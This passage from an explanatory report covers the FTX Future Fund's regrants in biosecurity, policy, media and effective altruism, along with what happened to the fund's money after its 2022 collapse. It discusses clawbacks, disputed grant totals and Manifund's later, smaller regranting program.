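The list has three regrants for biosecurity and emergency response. The largest is $175,000 for Braden Leach, the law graduate whose grant the fund approved within 24 hours.

Beckstead and colleagues cited the case to show why speed mattered, and wrote that the regrantor had "made the difference" between Leach joining a law firm and working on biosecurity policy. The evidence for this is better than for most grants. Leach had a specific alternative in the law firm's offer, and its deadline suggests he might have accepted it if the grant decision had been slower. The regrantor could also judge him by work he had already done.

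This is still the fund's own account of a success it chose to publicize. A biosecurity center or another foundation might have recruited Leach a year or two later, and his case is weak evidence of how often regrantors found people in his position. They can't have done so often in biosecurity, where there were only eleven regrants by mid-June.

A further $150,000 went towards creating the Active Longtermist Emergency Response Team (ALERT), an organization meant to respond quickly to global emergencies such as Covid-19. Another $150,000 paid for Moncef Slaoui to write a memoir, especially about directing Operation Warp Speed, the US government's program to speed up Covid-19 vaccine development.

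### Policy, media and the effective altruist movement

The $1 million for the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research organization in Washington, paid for a researcher and an assistant to spend three years on AI policy and the immigration of highly skilled workers. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, another Washington think tank, received $75,000 for a public event, meetings with policymakers and two podcast episodes on why immigration matters for national security. Neither of these long-established institutions was an effective altruist organization, so the grants fit the program's aim of reaching beyond the usual recipients.

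The media grants funded work that could reach a wide audience. School of Thinking received $250,000 for videos and social media posts about rationalism, longtermism and effective altruism. Lawrence Newport got $95,000 to launch a YouTube channel on similar subjects. Dwarkesh Patel, whom the fund called "a promising podcaster", received $76,000 to hire a research assistant and an editor, buy equipment and travel to interviews.

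Eight regrants supported the effective altruist movement or the people in it. Impact Markets received $215,000 to create a market in which investors pay for charitable projects early and earn a return if later funders judge that the projects did a lot of good. AntiEntropy received $120,000 to help organizations with their operations, and another project received $100,000 to plan legal services for the movement. An office in Zurich received $52,000 for a year's rent and furniture, and the Good Ancestors Project received $75,000 to start a longtermist organization in Australia. Fiona Pollack received $30,000 and Akash Wasil $26,000 to support students who wanted to work on major global problems.

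Much of this is what effective altruists call "meta" work, which supports other people's efforts to do good instead of tackling a problem directly. When discussing applications to the open call, Beckstead and colleagues had said they would like to see less meta work from the movement. Regrantors, however, had made more grants in effective altruism than in any field except AI.

### Criticism of particular choices

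Few people publicly objected to a specific regrant. Elizabeth, who had used her own grants to look for and try out research analysts and assistants, wrote after the collapse that FTX had "funded a lot of stupid things" as well as a long list of good ones. She mentioned that regrantors had supported the Warp Speed memoir, but didn't say whether she thought it was stupid.

The $150,000 regrant for Slaoui's memoir is easy to criticize. He was a former pharmaceutical executive whose story a commercial publisher might well have paid for, and the money would have covered several months of work for each of three or four AI safety researchers. But Warp Speed was a rare example of a government getting vaccines developed quickly, and a detailed account by the person who ran it could help in the next pandemic. Beckstead and colleagues included the memoir in a short list of medium-sized regrants they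 "found exciting".

They expected some regrants to look like poor bets in hindsight, though few looked that way to them in June 2022. They did not say which.

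## What happened to the money after mid-2022

By 1 September 2022, the Future Fund had made more than $160 million in grants and investments, according to the last total it announced. *Sam Bankman-Fried pledged billions to charity* (Kahn, 2022) treats this as the figure for the whole fund. If that is right, the fund had added about $28 million since mid-June, close to the $25 million in further grants it had said it would soon make.

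*The FTX charity fund Future Fund has committed over $210 million* (2022), a short October item from the cryptocurrency news site ChainCatcher, points to a larger sum. It cites the fund's own information that staff had committed over $160 million and regrantors had promised over $50 million more. This seems to be the only breakdown from after June.

The $50 million is plausible. Regrantors had moved about $31 million by mid-June, and at their average pace since the pilot began they would have reached about $53 million by September. It is less clear whether the $160 million includes that money. If it does, everything other than regranting grew by only about $10 million over the summer. If it doesn't, the other grants grew by about $60 million in eleven weeks, after the open call had closed, which would have required several very large awards. But the fund kept separate web pages for grants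 and regrants, so it could easily have published separate totals.

The $50 million leaves out the last weeks of the trial. Beckstead and colleagues had planned a review of the regrants for October, but it does not seem to have appeared. The program's final total and number of regrants are therefore unknown.

### The collapse

The fund's team resigned on Thursday 10 November 2022, and FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day. A later news summary from the American Bankruptcy Institute puts both events on Friday. But *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried’s charity FTX Future Fund have quit* (Reynolds, 2022), which was online by 8:07 a.m. New York time on Friday, dates the resignation to Thursday.

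In their open letter, the team wrote that there were "many committed grants that the Future Fund will be unable to honor". They also said they had "fundamental questions about the legitimacy and integrity of the business operations" that had paid for the fund. They did not list the unpaid grants or estimate their value, and nobody seems to have done so since.

### How much the fund had paid

In October 2022 the FTX Foundation said it had given away $140 million, including $90 million through the Future Fund. If the $90 million had all been paid out, the fund had paid a little over half of its commitments by the lower September total, or a little over two-fifths by the higher one. But the foundation may have counted installments that were not yet due, in which case the share was smaller.

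The fund also had no single bank account to examine. Manifold, the prediction-market site that had itself received a regrant, quotes a Puck article describing the fund as a collection of vehicles. They included a US charity called FTX Foundation Inc., several donor-advised funds belonging to board members, and undisclosed entities for backing companies. (A donor-advised fund is an account at a charity from which the donor recommends gifts.)

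The fund's website listed a $7.5 million grant to Our World in Data, which publishes statistics on global problems. Its director, Max Roser, told Kahn that the trustees had turned the offer down after due diligence and that the organization had received nothing. Totals based on the public list therefore include $7.5 million that the fund never paid.

Other grants were only partly paid. ProPublica, an investigative news organization, had a $5 million grant from Building a Stronger Future, a different Bankman-Fried charity. It received the first installment in February 2022, and the charity put the two due in April 2023 and April 2024 on hold. Regrants for long projects, such as the Federation of American Scientists' $1 million for three years of work, could also have lost later payments if the fund was paying them in stages. Someone with a three-month research grant approved in the spring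 had probably received all of it.

Evidence about individual regrants is thin. The blogger Elizabeth recalls that her regrantor let her redirect what was left of her money, so she was paid. University researchers also lost funding. One of them, named Kettnaker, told Reuters, as quoted by PYMNTS, of a "surreal moment" in which distant news and his own life "suddenly interlocked". According to the American Bankruptcy Institute's summary, at least 20 researchers at leading universities had grants of more than $100,000 each, and grants for university projects totaled over $13 million. Neither the news coverage nor the summary separates regrants from other grants.

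### Emergency support

Five days after the bankruptcy, Open Philanthropy, the foundation where Beckstead had worked, invited affected grantees to apply for help. *Open Phil is seeking applications from grantees impacted by recent events* (Stern 2022) covered people who had never received some or all of their money, and people who had been paid but wanted to set the money aside for FTX's creditors or depositors. Stern was unsure whether the law would let them return it.

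The offer was open only to applicants working on biosecurity, AI risk or building the longtermist community. This left out regrants for subjects such as immigration policy unless they were connected to one of those areas. Open Philanthropy would judge each project as it would any other, and it expected to become more selective because the movement now had less money. Stern warned that it might turn down a sizeable fraction of applicants but promised that it would give some weight to continuity. Open Philanthropy also looked for donors willing to put in at least $250,000 each.

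Regrantees who applied for rescue funding therefore faced the kind of full review that regranting had let them skip. Some had probably never written a proper application, because a regrantor had approached them.

### What the bankruptcy estate recovered

FTX's bankruptcy estate, which collects money for the company's creditors, began asking charities to return donations, which lawyers call a clawback. A court-appointed examiner reviewed the effort in 2024. *FTX Examiner Report*, a post by Molly on behalf of Open Philanthropy's in-house lawyers, quotes the main findings. The estate's law firm, Sullivan & Cromwell, had a list of over 1,200 charitable donations by FTX companies and pursued them in order of size, starting with the largest. By the time of the review, it had collected about $70 million from more than 50 non-profits without suing them.

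More than a third of that probably came from Effective Ventures, the charity group that then included the Centre for Effective Altruism. It paid the estate about $26.8 million, the full amount its entities had received from FTX and the FTX Foundation in 2022. Most of that funding had been for the Centre and Longview Philanthropy, which both received large staff-led grants. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI) also returned all its FTX money after settlement talks.

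The $70 million covers donations from across the FTX group, so it doesn't show what share of the Future Fund's grants was returned or how much came back from regrants. The examiner's findings suggest that small recipients were at less risk, because Sullivan & Cromwell had concluded that the smallest donations would cost more to recover than they were worth. Nearly two-thirds of the regrants made by mid-June were below $50,000. But outsiders didn't know the law firm's cutoff, and Molly knew of many people with grants under $50,000 who had received letters demanding the money.

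The estate's two-year deadline for suing grantees passed in November 2024. Molly explained in *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired* that grantees should be safe unless the estate had already sued them or they had signed an agreement extending the deadline. A demand letter alone did not extend it.

Two grantees replied to that post. One had decided the grant was probably too small for the estate to try to recover and, after the deadline passed, had given all of it to GiveDirectly and a GiveWell fund, which support people in poverty. The other, in New Zealand, said the estate might be able to sue under local law, which has a six-year limit, but doubted it would hire lawyers there over a fairly small grant. Neither said whether the money had come through a regrantor.

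The estate sued some recipients of donations. In January 2024 it asked the court to approve a $16 million settlement of one such suit (Wittenberg 2024, *FTX Strikes $16M Deal To End Donations Clawback Suit*). Shortly before the deadline, it filed over thirty suits within a few days. White, who writes a newsletter on the cryptocurrency industry, found that several were against political committees and non-profits. In July 2025 the estate agreed to drop six suits concerning $28.75 million in political donations, according to Law360's case record, *FTX Trading Ltd*. It is not clear whether any of these suits involved a regrant.

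The share of Future Fund grant money that was returned is still uncertain. The play-money Manifold market *What percentage of FTX Future Fund grant funds will ultimately be returned* gives an expected value of 26%. It counts only grants that were listed on the fund's website and paid out, and it excludes equity investments. Very few people have traded in it, so the 26% is weak evidence.

### Whether grants made after August 2022 had to be returned

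People often claim that grantees had to return money they received after about 11 August 2022. In *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, Stephen McAleese writes that "many" donations after that date had to be returned, so he leaves out grants made after 1 August.

The date probably comes from a US rule that often lets a bankruptcy estate undo payments a failing company made to its existing creditors in the 90 days before it filed. For FTX, that period began on 13 August. A charitable grant fits much better under a separate rule, which covers money that an insolvent company gave away without getting fair value in return and reaches back at least two years before the filing.

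The estate's conduct also contradicts the idea of an August cutoff. In its suit against Bankman-Fried's parents, the estate alleged that Stanford University had received about $5.5 million from FTX-related entities between November 2021 and May 2022. Fortune (2023) reported that Stanford would return its FTX gifts in full. In a case outside philanthropy, the estate sued the Bitcoin mining company Genesis Digital for $1.15 billion over transfers made between August 2021 and April 2022, then dropped the suit in June 2026 (Bloomberg Law, *FTX Trust Drops $1.15 Billion Lawsuit Against Genesis Digital*, 2026).

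Whatever the date of a payment, the estate had to reach a settlement or win in court to recover the money. Its lawyers might demand repayment from a regrantee paid in April and never contact one paid in September.

### Why later tallies differ

People who tried to add up the fund's giving after the collapse worked from different lists. In *How can I access information about FTX Fund grants*, a December 2022 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, ben.smith asked where to find the fund's grants and linked to archived copies of its grants and regrants pages. MarcusAbramovitch replied with a total of $132,745,920. McAleese's overview gives two more estimates, which cover only AI safety.

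| Source | Total | What it counts | Regrants included? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beckstead and colleagues | $132M | All 262 grants and investments to mid-June 2022 | Yes, $31M |
| Kahn | $160M | Awards to 1 September 2022 | Unclear |
| ChainCatcher | Over $210M | Commitments to 1 September 2022 | Yes, over $50M |
| MarcusAbramovitch, answering ben.smith | $132.7M | Apparently the archived public lists | Probably |
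| McAleese | $20M | AI safety, February to June 2022 | Yes, if taken from the June update |
| McAleese | $32M | AI safety in the public database, to August 2022 | Yes |

All six include at least some awards without confirmation that the fund paid them. News reports often blurred the difference between awards and payments. PYMNTS and the American Bankruptcy Institute wrote that the fund had "spent" $132 million, and the Puck article said it was already distributing $160 million.

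The near match between MarcusAbramovitch's total and the June figure looks like a coincidence. The June figure includes many grants that the fund never listed publicly, while the archived lists, from October and November, include grants made after June. MarcusAbramovitch was "pretty sure" that the lists were complete, but the fund had already announced at least $27 million more than his total.

McAleese's $20 million matches the AI total in the June update, $11 million of which came from regrantors. The $32 million comes from the public database, and McAleese's examples from it include Ought, ML Safety Scholars and the AI Impacts survey, all regrants. The database left out many grants, and McAleese may have defined AI safety differently from the fund, so the $12 million difference does not mean that AI giving rose by that much over the summer. McAleese also warns that the total is too high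 if many of the grants went unpaid.

The public grant lists also changed. A reader commenting on the FTX Future Fund's launch announcement noticed that a $470,000 grant to Charity Entrepreneurship, visible on 31 August 2022, had since disappeared. The same reader found another grant on the full list that was missing from both the open call and staff-led lists. Totals could therefore differ depending on when the copy used was made.

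### Manifund's smaller program

Manifund adopted the regranting model in 2023 with far less money. Its *Where regrantors give* lists 331 grants that 22 regrantors had made to 201 projects by mid-2026. The grants total $5.1 million, about the same as the Future Fund's single regrant to Ought. The mean grant is about $15,000, compared with $185,000 for the Future Fund's regrants.

Between April 2025 and June 2026, 14 Manifund regrantors made 146 grants worth $2.0 million, from a budget of $2.1 million. The median grant was about $6,500, and more than nine in ten were below $50,000. The largest was $200,000 from Neel Nanda to Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to very advanced AI. Four other regrantors brought Forethought's total to $365,000. Many of the smallest grants paid for expenses such as conference trips.

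Those 14 people gave about $140,000 each on average, though two gave only $100 apiece. The Future Fund had set aside roughly $1 million per regrantor, though many budgets were much smaller. Manifund's regrantors used nearly all their money, while the Future Fund's had used less than a third of theirs by mid-June 2022.

Manifund, which names its regrantors, accepts that some grants should not be made public and suggests that regrantors send those to other funders, such as the Long-Term Future Fund. One early regrantor found that the publicity helped, because they decided more carefully when they didn't want to look foolish in front of professional peers.

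The same regrantor thought a $50,000 budget was too small to make full use of a wide network. People did not propose ideas such as getting a talented person to start a new organization, because those would have cost more than the whole budget. The regrantor made eight grants, including $8,000 to the emergency response team ALERT and $10,000 to the Good Ancestors Project in Australia. The Future Fund's regrantors had given $150,000 to ALERT and $75,000 to the Good Ancestors Project.
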